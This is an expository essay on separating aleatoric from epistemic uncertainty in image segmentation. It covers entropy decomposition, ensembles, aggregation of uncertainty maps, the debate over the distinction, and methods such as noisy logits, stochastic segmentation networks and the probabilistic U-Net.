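# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in image segmentation, and whether simulated input noise can isolate the aleatoric part

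## What does it mean for a segmentation model to be uncertain in two ways?

Image segmentation divides an image into regions by giving every pixel a label, such as road, car or tumour. Doctors, carmakers and mapmakers use neural networks for this, and because a wrong outline can have serious consequences, they want to know which labels to distrust. A label can be uncertain for two reasons. In aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, the image doesn't contain enough information to determine the label, because a shadow or a blur hides the relevant detail. In epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, the image contains enough information, but the network has learned too little to find the label. Training on more images can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, because it can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

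### From an image to a probability for every pixel

A segmentation model can be used to decide whether each pixel in an aerial photograph of a city shows a building. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *How Certain are Uncertainty Estimates?*, built a dataset for this task from 3D models of Berlin. They rendered 10,000 image patches from above, at 0.3 metres per pixel, and paired each with a mask, a second image of the same size that marks the building pixels. At that scale the edge of a roof rarely falls exactly between two pixels, so a pixel on the edge covers some roof and some pavement, but the mask can only mark it as building or not building.

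A segmentation network such as the U-Net, a common design that Wang and colleagues also used, takes in the whole patch and computes one score per class for every pixel. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. With a score *a* for building and *b* for background,

p(building) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

Scores of 2 and 0 give a probability of about 0.88 for building. The predicted mask assigns each pixel its more probable class, so a pixel with a building probability of 0.51 looks the same in the mask as one with 0.99.

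Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its scores, to make the labels in the training masks as probable as possible. The usual penalty at a pixel is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. Suppose the network receives identical input for a hundred edge pixels, and the masks label 70 of them as building. The average penalty is lowest when the network gives "building" a probability of 0.7, and it is much higher when that probability is close to 0 or 1. The network's outputs can therefore reflect ambiguity even though nobody labelled any pixel "ambiguous".

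That holds for a network that has minimised its penalty on plenty of representative data. *A Review of Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Probabilistic Image Segmentation* (Valiuddin, van Sloun and colleagues, 2024) points out that in practice the softmax values of modern networks rarely match the true probabilities. If a network is calibrated, about 70% of the pixels to which it assigns a building probability of 0.7 are in fact building. Many networks need a correction after training to be calibrated.

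### Two reasons for a doubtful pixel

The standard definitions in computer vision come from *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017). The paper describes aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations. This uncertainty about an image's label remains however much training data the model has seen. The paper describes epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model, which enough data would explain away. A better model could also reduce it.

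The mixed pixel on the roof edge is an aleatoric case, and so is a tree that overhangs the eaves. A network trained on thousands of houses may well extend the wall in a straight line under the leaves, but if this house has a porch there, nothing in the photograph shows it. Besides such occlusions, Valiuddin and colleagues list sensor noise, insufficient resolution and variation within a class as causes of aleatoric uncertainty.

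Medical images supply the most familiar examples, since a tumour often fades into the tissue around it and has no crisp border. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) used MRI scans on which four senior radiologists had independently outlined tumours behind the nose, and took the differences between the outlines as a sign of ambiguity in the image. In their lung scans, which also had four outlines per image, the radiologists disagreed mainly over whether a nodule was present at all, rather than where its border lay.

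The uncertainty is epistemic when the network trained on Berlin is given a photograph of a desert village with flat mud roofs. A person may trace the houses easily, and the network might need only a few hundred labelled photographs of similar villages to do the same. Such a difference between a model's training images and the images it is later used on is called distribution shift. Kendall and Gal show a milder case, a street scene in which their network fails to mark a footpath. Their map of epistemic uncertainty is bright over the failure, but their aleatoric map is not. This is a single picture chosen as an illustration, but it shows why two maps would be useful.

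The two kinds of uncertainty also have different uses. Someone choosing images for human annotation wants those the model can still learn from. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that selecting by total uncertainty wastes annotators' effort on images that are simply noisy, where the model learns little from extra labels. Epistemic uncertainty should be the better signal for spotting images unlike the training data, and aleatoric uncertainty for predicting where radiologists will disagree. These uses assume that a given uncertainty is one kind or the other, but Gillis and Trappenberg regard that classification as partly a matter of modelling convention.

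### Splitting the entropy

To put numbers on the two parts, most researchers start from Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k),

where the sum runs over the classes *k*. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. For two classes the entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5 each, the uncertainty of a fair coin. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.469 bits.

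The entropy of a single network's output cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because an output of 0.5 may reflect a mixed pixel or poor training. The standard approach is therefore to compare several plausible models, meaning models that fit the training data about equally well. One way to get them is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights, which gives an ensemble. The members should agree where the training data determine the answer, but their predictions differ where the data leave it open.

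Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out the reasoning. Average the models' probabilities and take the entropy of the average: this is the total uncertainty. Now suppose that someone told us which model is the right one. Any entropy left in that model's prediction cannot come from doubt about the model, so it must come from noise in the data. We do not know which model is right, so we take the mean of this leftover entropy over all the plausible ones. That mean, the expected entropy, is the aleatoric part. The difference between the total and the expected entropy is the mutual information between the label and the model's weights, or in plainer words the amount by which learning the right weights would reduce our uncertainty about the label. It is the epistemic part:

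total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

The equation is a classical identity of information theory and holds for any set of models. Calling its two terms aleatoric and epistemic is an interpretation, and it is a good one only if the models represent the possibilities that the data leave open. The split is still commonly used. For example, the benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software package, applies it to ensembles of ten networks.

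The table illustrates this with two models and one pixel. It gives each model's probability that the pixel shows a building and the resulting quantities in bits.

| Model A | Model B | Total entropy | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
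| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.000 |

When both models output 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the total is 1 bit. Each model also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero and the whole bit counts as aleatoric. When one model outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is again 0.5 and the total again 1 bit. But each model is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.469 bits, and the remaining 0.531 bits come from disagreement between the models. Someone who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell these two pixels apart.

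Mutual information can be low for models that disagree if each model's prediction is diffuse, which Gillis and Trappenberg report as a known criticism of the measure. For example, the models that output 0.6 and 0.4 favour opposite labels, yet their mutual information is only 0.029 bits. The uncertainty in the first row of the table also counts as aleatoric regardless of why the models agree, even if both output 0.5 because they lacked the same training images.

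A simpler measure, the standard deviation of the models' probabilities, measures only how much the models disagree. It is 0 when two models both output 0.5, even though that pixel is as ambiguous as possible. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) describes this problem in medical scans, where points with every prediction near 0.5 looked certain on a map of standard deviations. The paper combines the standard deviation with the mean entropy of the predictions to fix this.

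Published labels for these quantities can be wrong. *Self-Supervised Tree-level Biomass Estimation in Urban Environments* (2026), which maps tree crowns from the air with an ensemble of 25 models, labels the entropy of the averaged prediction "aleatoric", although it is the total uncertainty. It then adds the mutual information to get its own total, which counts disagreement between the models twice. For the models at 0.9 and 0.1, that sum would be 1.531 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two classes.

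### What changes when there are many pixels

Everything so far also applies to a network that gives one label to a whole photograph. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so it produces an uncertainty map with one value per pixel. For a 512 × 512 patch from Wang and colleagues, the map has 262,144 values.

The labels of neighbouring pixels are correlated, so adding up the entropy of each pixel can overstate the uncertainty of the whole segmentation. Suppose that a shadow leaves two positions for a wall equally likely, three pixels apart, and that the wall is 40 pixels long. Each of the 120 pixels between the two positions then has probability 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit, which adds up to 120 bits. But the joint uncertainty is only 1 bit, because knowing which position is correct fixes all 120 labels. As Valiuddin and colleagues explain, an ordinary softmax output treats the pixels as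 independent given the image, so drawing a label for each pixel from its own probability produces speckle instead of a wall in one place or the other. Models that represent these correlations have become a research area of their own.

Uncertainty also concentrates at borders. Kendall and Gal found more aleatoric uncertainty along the outlines of objects and on objects far from the camera. The tree-crown study reports its highest values at class boundaries and where crowns overlap, though its measure is actually total entropy. Epistemic uncertainty can also be high at borders, so a bright border on an uncertainty map does not show which kind is present. In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) trained a network on street scenes from a video game and tested it on real ones. The change of setting raised the uncertainty at boundaries and made it more diffuse.

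A hospital that wants to send doubtful scans to a specialist has to rank whole scans, which requires reducing each uncertainty map to one score. In *ValUES*, a framework for testing uncertainty methods in segmentation, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) treat this aggregation as a separate component that image classification does not need, and argue that the field has neglected it.

The default is to average uncertainty over all pixels, and the average depends heavily on what is in the picture. A single house of 12 by 12 metres in a Berlin patch measures 40 by 40 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel, and an uncertain rim two pixels wide along its edge holds roughly 320 pixels. At 1 bit each, these pixels give a patch average of about 0.001 bits. Ten such houses give an average ten times as high, although no edge is harder to place. Christensen and colleagues found the same effect in lung scans, where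 a plain average could make an image seem unfamiliar simply because its nodule was large, or familiar because it was small. They divided by border length instead. *Rel-UNet* (2025) makes a similar correction for kidney tumours, dividing the summed entropy by the size of the contour.

Guarino and colleagues compared ways of aggregating uncertainty on ten tests in which the resulting score had to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In six of them, the plain average did little better than guessing. It succeeded when the unfamiliar images were malignant lung nodules, but these are larger, so their size probably explains part of that result. No method was best on every test, though averaging within each predicted class, excluding the background, was among the most dependable. *U-SEG* (2026), a broad comparison of segmentation methods, also found no clear best measure of uncertainty.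 Total entropy was best at flagging failures in one type of segmentation, while expected entropy roughly tied with an ad hoc score in another. So when two studies report different "aleatoric uncertainty" for similar images, the difference may come entirely from how they aggregated it.

One proposal for isolating the aleatoric part is to add simulated sensor noise to many copies of an image and run each copy through a single trained network with fixed weights, rather than through a set of models. Only the input changes between runs, so the spread of the outputs is treated as aleatoric under this proposal.

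## Is irreducible uncertainty a fact about the image or about how the problem is set up?

Isolating aleatoric uncertainty with simulated noise assumes that an image has a definite amount of it. The tree that overhangs the eaves gives a reason to doubt this. The photograph doesn't show whether there is a porch under the leaves, but anyone could walk round the house and look, or photograph it again from the air in winter. The uncertainty is therefore irreducible only if this photograph is all we have.

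### The modeller's choice

Engineers argued over such cases before machine-learning researchers did. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) discuss the models engineers use to estimate the risk of structural failure. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' usual form of "aleatoric") if the modeller foresees no such possibility. The classification therefore depends on the modeller's judgement of whether the uncertainty can be reduced.

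The best argument for their position is that the label on an uncertainty can change while nothing in the world does. Someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss with better than even odds, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, although people usually treat the outcome as pure chance. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) apply Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's reasoning to a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. Its uncertainty about the answer counts as epistemic while it can still ask, and as aleatoric once it stops, until it has another question to ask. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the distinction is a decision about where to stop refining, "not a property of the world".

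Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen think the choice still matters, mainly because epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other. Suppose that each of two beams has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both beams fail is 1%. If the 10% instead reflects doubt about whether the steel in both beams is faulty, the chance that both fail is 10%. An engineer who mistakes the second case for the first will underestimate the risk that both fail by a factor of ten. The same problem arises in segmentation, where independent sensor noise causes errors in scattered pixels, but a network that was not trained on flat mud roofs may miss a whole village.

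One objection to the view that irreducible uncertainty depends entirely on the modeller comes from physics. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that a richer model can often turn apparent noise into structure, but argues that this view "has clear limits" in fundamental physics, where the theory itself contains irreducible randomness. Photographs contain some of this randomness, since quantum theory gives only probabilities for how many photons will reach the sensor. This matters less for segmentation than it might seem, because the network has to predict the label, not the photon count, and a longer exposure can make the label clearer even though each photon arrives as randomly as before.

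A more serious difficulty is that the definition does not specify a quantity that an experiment could measure. If two hospitals have the same scan and the same network, but only one plans to buy a better scanner, then under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition that hospital should call the uncertainty from a blurred border epistemic and the other should call it aleatory. This works well enough for planning, but no test on the scan could show that either hospital had the amount of aleatory uncertainty wrong. To get a measurable quantity, the modeller has to write down the modelling choices and hold them fixed.

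### What a fixed setting leaves open

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, do this with four ingredients: the possible inputs, the possible labels, the hypothesis space (all the functions that the learning method can choose from) and the joint probability with which inputs and labels occur. For an image *x* and a label *y*, these determine

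p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x),

which is the share of cases with label *y* among all the cases that produce image *x*. Someone who knew every probability on the right-hand side could still be unsure of the label, and that remaining uncertainty is the aleatoric part.

All other uncertainty is epistemic, and it has two sources. The hypothesis space may be too narrow to contain the best possible predictor, and limited training data may prevent training from finding the best function in that space. More data of the same kind reduce only the uncertainty from the second source.

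In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes overlap when the learner is given one feature of each case, and separate completely when it is given a second as well. Similarly, a grey flat roof and a grey car park may have the same brightness in an aerial photograph, but adding the height of each pixel from a laser scan separates them. A model with more inputs is also harder to fit and needs more data, so in general, they say, adding features lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that neither kind is absolute, and quote Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in support. But their own view leaves less to the modeller's choice, because although two people may disagree about which inputs to use, p(y | x) is fixed once they agree on the inputs, the labels and the probabilities.

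Defining aleatoric uncertainty by p(y | x) makes it independent of the hypothesis space. Some researchers instead define it as the uncertainty that the best model in a given class would still have after unlimited data. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the two definitions contradict each other whenever the class is too simple. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, demonstrate the conflict on an artificial two-class problem with a curved boundary and known true probabilities. With 20,000 training examples, networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. Wider networks removed the excess, but more data could not have, so someone who defines aleatoric uncertainty as what data cannot reduce would have wrongly attributed it to noise.

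The same experiments undermine the usual description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data reduces. A network flexible enough for the problem was overconfident when it had few examples. As it received more, its predictions moved closer to the truth and it became less certain. A rise in a network's uncertainty may therefore be an improvement, and a fall doesn't prove that it has learned anything.

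There is also a philosophical objection to p(y | x) itself. This house either has a porch or it doesn't, so it is unclear what a probability of 0.7 means. *It's all in your head* (2026) cites the statistician Bruno de Finetti's claim that probabilities have no objective existence, and argues that they always express a rational degree of belief, even when the uncertainty is caused by chance. In machine learning, one can answer the objection by reading p(y | x) as a frequency in a population, so that 0.7 means 70% of all the scenes that would produce this photograph have a porch. But the frequency depends on which population is chosen. If 90% of such houses have porches in one suburb and 20% do in another, the same photograph carries 0.469 bits of uncertainty in the first and 0.722 in the second. I think this is the clearest sign that aleatoric uncertainty depends on more than the image.

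We can't count the frequency directly, because exactly the same photograph almost never occurs twice. A model has to estimate it from similar images, and the estimate can be wrong. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* makes this point about wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers know its statistics only through limited historical records, so the uncertainty in their model of that randomness is epistemic.

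### One word for several quantities

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think the problem is more fundamental than missing details, because researchers want to discuss many different quantities and the scheme has only two terms. They trace at least four meanings of "aleatoric" to the influential papers of 2016 and 2017, including Kendall and Gal's.

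Suppose that a network segments lung scans, and that one very consistent radiologist drew its training masks while four others, who often disagree, drew its test masks. "Aleatoric uncertainty" could then mean any of four quantities. It might be the variation in the training labels, which is small, or the variation in the test labels, which is large. It might be the uncertainty that the network would have after training on unlimited data, which depends on the kind of network as well as on the radiologist. Or it might be the expected entropy of the current network's predictions after training on perhaps fifty scans. These quantities can be equal in special cases, but it is a mistake to measure one and draw conclusions about another.

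Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from a decision instead. Someone must choose an action *a* without knowing the truth *z*, and a loss ℓ(a, z) says how bad each outcome would be. The uncertainty in a set of beliefs *p* is the expected loss of the best available action:

h(p) = minₐ Σ p(z) ℓ(a, z).

If the action is to report a probability and the loss is the negative logarithm used in training, h is the Shannon entropy. If the action is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. Other losses can give quite different rankings. Suppose that the loss is 10 for missing a tumour, 1 for a false alarm, and 0 for a correct decision. At a tumour probability of 0.5, the best action is to raise the alarm, with an expected loss of 0.5. At a probability of 0.1, raising the alarm is still best, but the expected loss is 0.9. The pixel at 0.1 is therefore more uncertain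 for this decision, although its entropy is less than half that of the pixel at 0.5.

One way to split the uncertainty is to ask how much of it would disappear, on average, if the learner received unlimited further data. That part is reducible and the rest is irreducible. The answer depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. For example, a hospital that keeps adding scans from one ward and a hospital that samples every ward may end up with different "irreducible" uncertainty for the same patient. The dependence on the policy disappears only under strict conditions, including a correctly specified model and exact updating.

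They also test the standard entropy split on models simple enough for exact calculation, where unlimited data are certain to reveal the truth. Even so, mutual information could differ greatly from the reduction in uncertainty that more data actually produced, because a model with little data simulates future data badly. The error shrank as the data grew. Expected entropy and mutual information are thus estimates of the irreducible and reducible parts, and they can be poor when data are scarce, which is when people most want to know how much more data would help.

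Alamri and colleagues describe a 2026 reply by Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues, which argues that such failures come from particular mathematical frameworks and do not undermine the distinction. What counts as reducible depends on what the stated setup allows to change, so an uncertainty may well be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another. Alamri and colleagues agree that the words have a clear meaning once the setup is stated, but find them overloaded in practice. They also mention a 2026 definition based on posterior risk, which comes with a partly synthetic benchmark where the true values are known. Kirchhof and colleagues are more critical of the distinction but would still keep the words, provided that authors immediately say what they mean by them.

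Bickford Smith and colleagues' criticism seems right to me, within limits. It is very damaging to the many studies that switch from one quantity to another, but much less so to a definition that picks one quantity and keeps to it. The other quantities then need other names.

### What the distinction is for

The practical case for distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty is that it helps people decide what to do next. They can often wait, look for more information or decline to decide, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may make no difference to someone who must decide immediately. Labelling more scans helps if the uncertainty is epistemic, but if it is aleatoric the team needs a better image. A radiologist who looks at the same scan may recognise something the network has never learned. If the scan doesn't contain the information, the radiologist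 can help only by bringing in something else, such as the patient's history or a biopsy.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the optimal strategies for choosing training examples and for detecting unfamiliar inputs do not match the scores researchers commonly use for epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier also co-wrote the paper, so this criticism does not come from opponents of the aleatoric-epistemic distinction.

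Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information selected better training examples than total entropy did, even though it tended to be a worse estimate of how far the model's uncertainty would fall in the long run. They tentatively suggest that mutual information better tracks how much information the next example will provide about the model's weights, which matters when examples arrive one at a time. If so, a score may be useful for a task without measuring what its name suggests, so success at the task is weak evidence that the score has isolated epistemic uncertainty.

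Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can also take more effort than it is worth. National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews guidance on earthquake hazards that required the separation, and estimates that handling uncertainty would take much, if not most, of the effort in any analysis that followed the guidance. A report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, describes the view that an ambiguous classification is unimportant if it doesn't affect the insights relevant to a decision, and sets out to test this by classifying the same inputs in different ways. The same check makes sense for segmentation, since a hospital that would repeat the scan for either kind of uncertainty doesn't need to tell them apart.

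### Noise, a hidden wall and a vague instruction

For a single exposure, the uncertainty caused by sensor noise is aleatoric. Suppose roofs have a true brightness of 0.6 and pavement 0.4, both are equally common, and the sensor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A pixel with a reading of 0.55 then has a probability of about 0.56 of being roof, and the entropy of its label is 0.99 bits. More training cannot reduce this uncertainty if the network has only this reading.

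If the camera takes sixteen frames of the same scene and averages them, and the noise is independent from frame to frame, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of four, to 0.05. An average reading of 0.55 now gives a roof probability of 0.98 and an entropy of 0.13 bits. A longer exposure has a similar effect. Most of the uncertainty was therefore due to allowing only a single exposure. But averaging doesn't remove a sensor fault that repeats in every frame, a patient may move between frames, and a longer X-ray exposure means more radiation. In the X-ray case, the uncertainty remains because a doctor has decided that removing it isn't worth the harm.

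Better measurements reduce uncertainty on average, but they can increase it for a particular pixel. If the single frame had read 0.7, the roof probability would have been 0.73 and the entropy 0.84 bits. If the sixteen frames then averaged 0.5, the probability would fall to 0.5 and the entropy would rise to 1 bit, because the extra frames would have offset the first frame's misleading evidence for roof.

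Averaging frames doesn't help with the wall hidden by a tree, because the viewpoint and season are fixed and the leaves block the wall in every frame. A photograph from the street, a winter flight or the city's building plans could show it. Such additions play the same role as Hüllermeier and Waegeman's second feature and have the same drawback. A network trained on single aerial photographs can't use a street view until somebody collects pairs of views and trains it on them, so some of the aleatoric uncertainty temporarily becomes epistemic.

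Annotators can disagree for reasons unrelated to the camera or the viewpoint. If ten people are asked to outline every building, five may include carports and five may leave them out. Each carport pixel then has a label probability of 0.5 and carries 1 bit of uncertainty, even in a perfectly sharp photograph. This uncertainty is irreducible only if the instruction is held fixed. Adding "include anything with a roof" could remove all of it without any new images, although someone would have to redraw the old masks before a network could learn the new rule.

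Some disagreement would remain whatever instructions the annotators were given, as when radiologists place the border of a faint tumour differently. The uncertainty then depends on what "true label" means. It could mean the outline that a randomly chosen radiologist would draw, or the actual extent of the tumour, which a pathologist might establish from tissue. If four radiologists all misread the same shadow in the same way, their outlines show no uncertainty, but the extent of the tumour remains in doubt. A second scan might change both the distribution of outlines and what is known about the tumour's extent, but a biopsy result that the radiologists never see can change only the latter.

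### A working definition

From here on, aleatoric uncertainty means the spread of p(label | observed image), the distribution of the true label given the recorded image, when the sensor, resolution, labelling rule and population of scenes are fixed. The two suburbs illustrate why the population is fixed. The labelling rule includes the instruction and the source of the label, whether one radiologist, a panel or a laboratory test. For a single pixel, the entropy of this distribution measures the spread in bits.

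A classifier that outputs exactly these probabilities is called Bayes-optimal. Any difference between a real network's outputs and these probabilities is epistemic, including errors that arise because the network is too simple for the task. The expected entropy of an ensemble is only an estimate of the entropy of the true distribution.

The observed image includes its noise. Another exposure of the same roof is a different image with its own label distribution, and its aleatoric uncertainty may be higher or lower.

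## How do segmentation methods estimate each part?

Training data contain only samples from p(label | observed image), such as one mask for a roof or four radiologists' outlines for a lung scan. *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?* (2021) treats each annotation in an ambiguous task as a draw from an unknown distribution given the image. To estimate the aleatoric part, a method has to recover that distribution from the draws, and for the epistemic part it has to estimate how wrong the recovered distribution might be.

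### Noise on the scores

An ordinary softmax network already estimates the aleatoric part through its output probabilities. Kendall and Gal gave the network a second output. For each class at each pixel, it produces a mean score *f* (researchers call the scores logits) and a standard deviation σ. The program then adds Gaussian noise of that size to the scores *T* times, applies the softmax each time and averages the resulting probabilities. If *c* is the correct class, the penalty at the pixel is

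L = −log [ (1/T) Σₜ softmax(f + σεₜ)꜀ ],

where each εₜ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise.) Nobody supplies the right value of σ. Training finds it from the labels alone, because a badly chosen σ raises the penalty.

Suppose the score for background exceeds the score for building by 4 at some pixel. Without noise, the background probability is 0.98, so the penalty is 0.02 if the label is background and 4.02 if it is building. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the difference between the scores lowers the background probability, averaged over the noise, to 0.82, and the two penalties become 0.20 and 1.71. The noise therefore raises the penalty by 0.18 for a background label and lowers it by 2.31 for a building label, so it reduces the average penalty when more than about 7% of such pixels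 are labelled building.

The noise also reduces the influence of pixels that the network can't fit. When the label is building, the slope of the penalty with respect to the score difference drops from 0.98 to about 0.33, so this pixel contributes about a third as much to the gradient. Kendall and Gal call this effect learned loss attenuation. It is easier to see in their version for predicting a number, such as the distance to an object, where the penalty for an error *r* is r²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ². For an error of 3, the penalty is 4.5 at σ = 1 but 1.6 at σ = 3. The second term keeps the network from predicting a huge σ everywhere.

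For a single pixel with two classes, the extra output doesn't make any new predictions possible, since a score difference of 1.5 with no noise also gives 0.82. Kendall and Gal call these classifiers "peculiar", because every classification task already has uncertainty that depends on the input. Any benefit must come from how the noise changes training, and in their experiments the benefit was small. They measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the prediction and the mask both assign to a class divided by the area that either assigns to it. On CamVid, a set of road scenes with 367 training images, the noisy scores raised the IoU from 67.1% to 67.4%. Modelling epistemic uncertainty alone gave 67.2%, and modelling both gave 67.5%, a record in 2017. These differences shouldn't carry much weight, because their own version of the baseline network had already beaten the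 published one by 0.2 points. On NYUv2, a harder set of indoor scenes, the IoU rose from 36.5% to 37.3%.

To study the effect of training set size, they trained on a quarter, half or all of CamVid, and also tested on the unrelated indoor scenes.

| Training set | Test set | IoU (%) | Aleatoric entropy | Epistemic variance (×10⁻³) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 57.2 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
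| Half of CamVid | CamVid | 62.9 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | 67.5 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | – | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 | – | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Kendall and Gal conclude that more training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but leaves aleatoric uncertainty roughly constant, and that only epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images. In their segmentation results, epistemic uncertainty behaves as they describe, falling by 31% as the training set grows and rising almost ninefold on indoor scenes. But aleatoric uncertainty is 47% higher with half of the data than with a quarter, and for the fully trained network it more than doubles on the indoor scenes, which contradicts their conclusion. Their depth experiment supports them better, because the aleatoric variance hardly changes with the amount of data and does not rise on the unfamiliar set.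 Arguably, the indoor scenes have no true aleatoric value in the segmentation experiment, because a photograph of a kitchen has no correct label among road-scene classes. Even so, the aleatoric map would mislead anyone who expected it to ignore unfamiliar scenes.

### Why the samples come out speckled

Kendall and Gal draw the noise for each pixel separately, so their samples have the same flaw as masks drawn from an ordinary softmax output. If a wall could be in either of two positions, the samples show speckle instead of a wall in one position or the other.

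*Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a line of 21 pixels. The first seven are always on, the last seven are always off, and the middle seven are either all on or all off, with equal probability. A model with independent noise learned the correct average and which pixels were uncertain, but its samples had random dots in the middle, because seven independent pixels with equal odds of being on or off all match in only 1 of 64 samples on average. Its log-likelihood was −4.87, almost exactly the value for seven such pixels (−4.85). A model with correlated noise reached −0.93, close to the best possible value of −0.69.

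Their stochastic segmentation network (SSN) gets this correlation by drawing all the scores in an image from one joint Gaussian. The network outputs the mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly the noise at any two pixels moves together. For a patch of 128 × 128 pixels and two classes, there are 32,768 scores, and the full matrix would have more than a billion entries. Monteiro and colleagues therefore restrict it to the form

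Σ = PPᵀ + D,

where *P* has only a few columns (ten in their lung experiments) and *D* contains a separate variance for each score. That needs about 360,000 numbers. To draw a sample, the program computes

η = μ + Pz + √D ε,

where *z* holds one random number per column of *P* and ε holds one per score. Each column is a map over the whole image, and a single random number scales it up or down. For the wall, one column could have large values at the pixels between the two positions and zeros elsewhere. A positive draw would make all of them building, and a negative draw would make all of them pavement.

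The penalty has to change as well:

L = −log [ (1/M) Σₘ Πᵢ p(yᵢ | ηᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾) ].

Here *i* runs over pixels and *m* over sampled score maps. The product over pixels is inside the average, so each sampled map is scored on how well it fits the whole mask. Kendall and Gal average over samples at each pixel first and then combine the pixels. Their penalty is therefore the same whether or not neighbouring pixels vary together across samples, so training with it cannot teach the network this correlation.

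Stochastic segmentation networks (SSNs) can be hard to train. In the toy problem, the ideal covariance is infinite, so Monteiro and colleagues had to train the mean first and stop before the numbers overflowed. In brain scans, the air around the head caused similar trouble until they masked it out.

To test the samples, they used LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans that has become the standard benchmark for ambiguous segmentation. Twelve radiologists worked on it, four per scan. Because no single mask is correct, researchers score whole sets of masks with the squared generalised energy distance:

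D² = 2E[d(S, Y)] − E[d(S, S′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)].

*S* and *S′* are masks from the model, *Y* and *Y′* are masks from the radiologists, and *d* is 1 − IoU. The distance is zero if the two sets have the same distribution. If a model always produces the same mask, the second term is zero, however good the mask is. A plain U-Net scored 0.607 and the version with independent noise scored 0.622, so pixel noise on its own didn't improve the score. The SSN scored 0.225.

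### One hidden choice for the whole image

Two years earlier, Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2018), in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images*, had used another method to make the labels of different pixels vary together. In one of their examples, a patch of fur under a sofa could belong to a cat or a dog. A pixelwise network gives every pixel in the patch a 50% probability of each, but a useful sample would label the whole patch as one animal.

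The model represents such choices with a latent variable *z*, a short list of hidden numbers (six worked best). A small network, the prior net, takes the image and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over *z*. The model draws a *z* from this Gaussian, appends it to the final U-Net features at every pixel, and passes the result through three small layers that produce the mask. All pixels receive the same *z*, so their labels can switch from cat to dog together. The model can produce another mask for the same image by drawing a new *z* and rerunning only those three layers.

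During training, a second small network, the posterior net, receives the image together with one annotator's mask and finds a region of the hidden space for that mask. The penalty has two parts:

L = cross-entropy + β · KL(posterior ‖ prior).

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for failing to reproduce the annotator's mask. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior lies from the prior, and β sets its weight. If three radiologists outline a nodule and the fourth leaves the scan blank, the prior has to cover both the region of the hidden space that produces outlines and the region that produces blank masks, with more probability on the outlines. In a version with two hidden numbers, one roughly controlled the lesion's size, down to no lesion, and the other controlled its shape.

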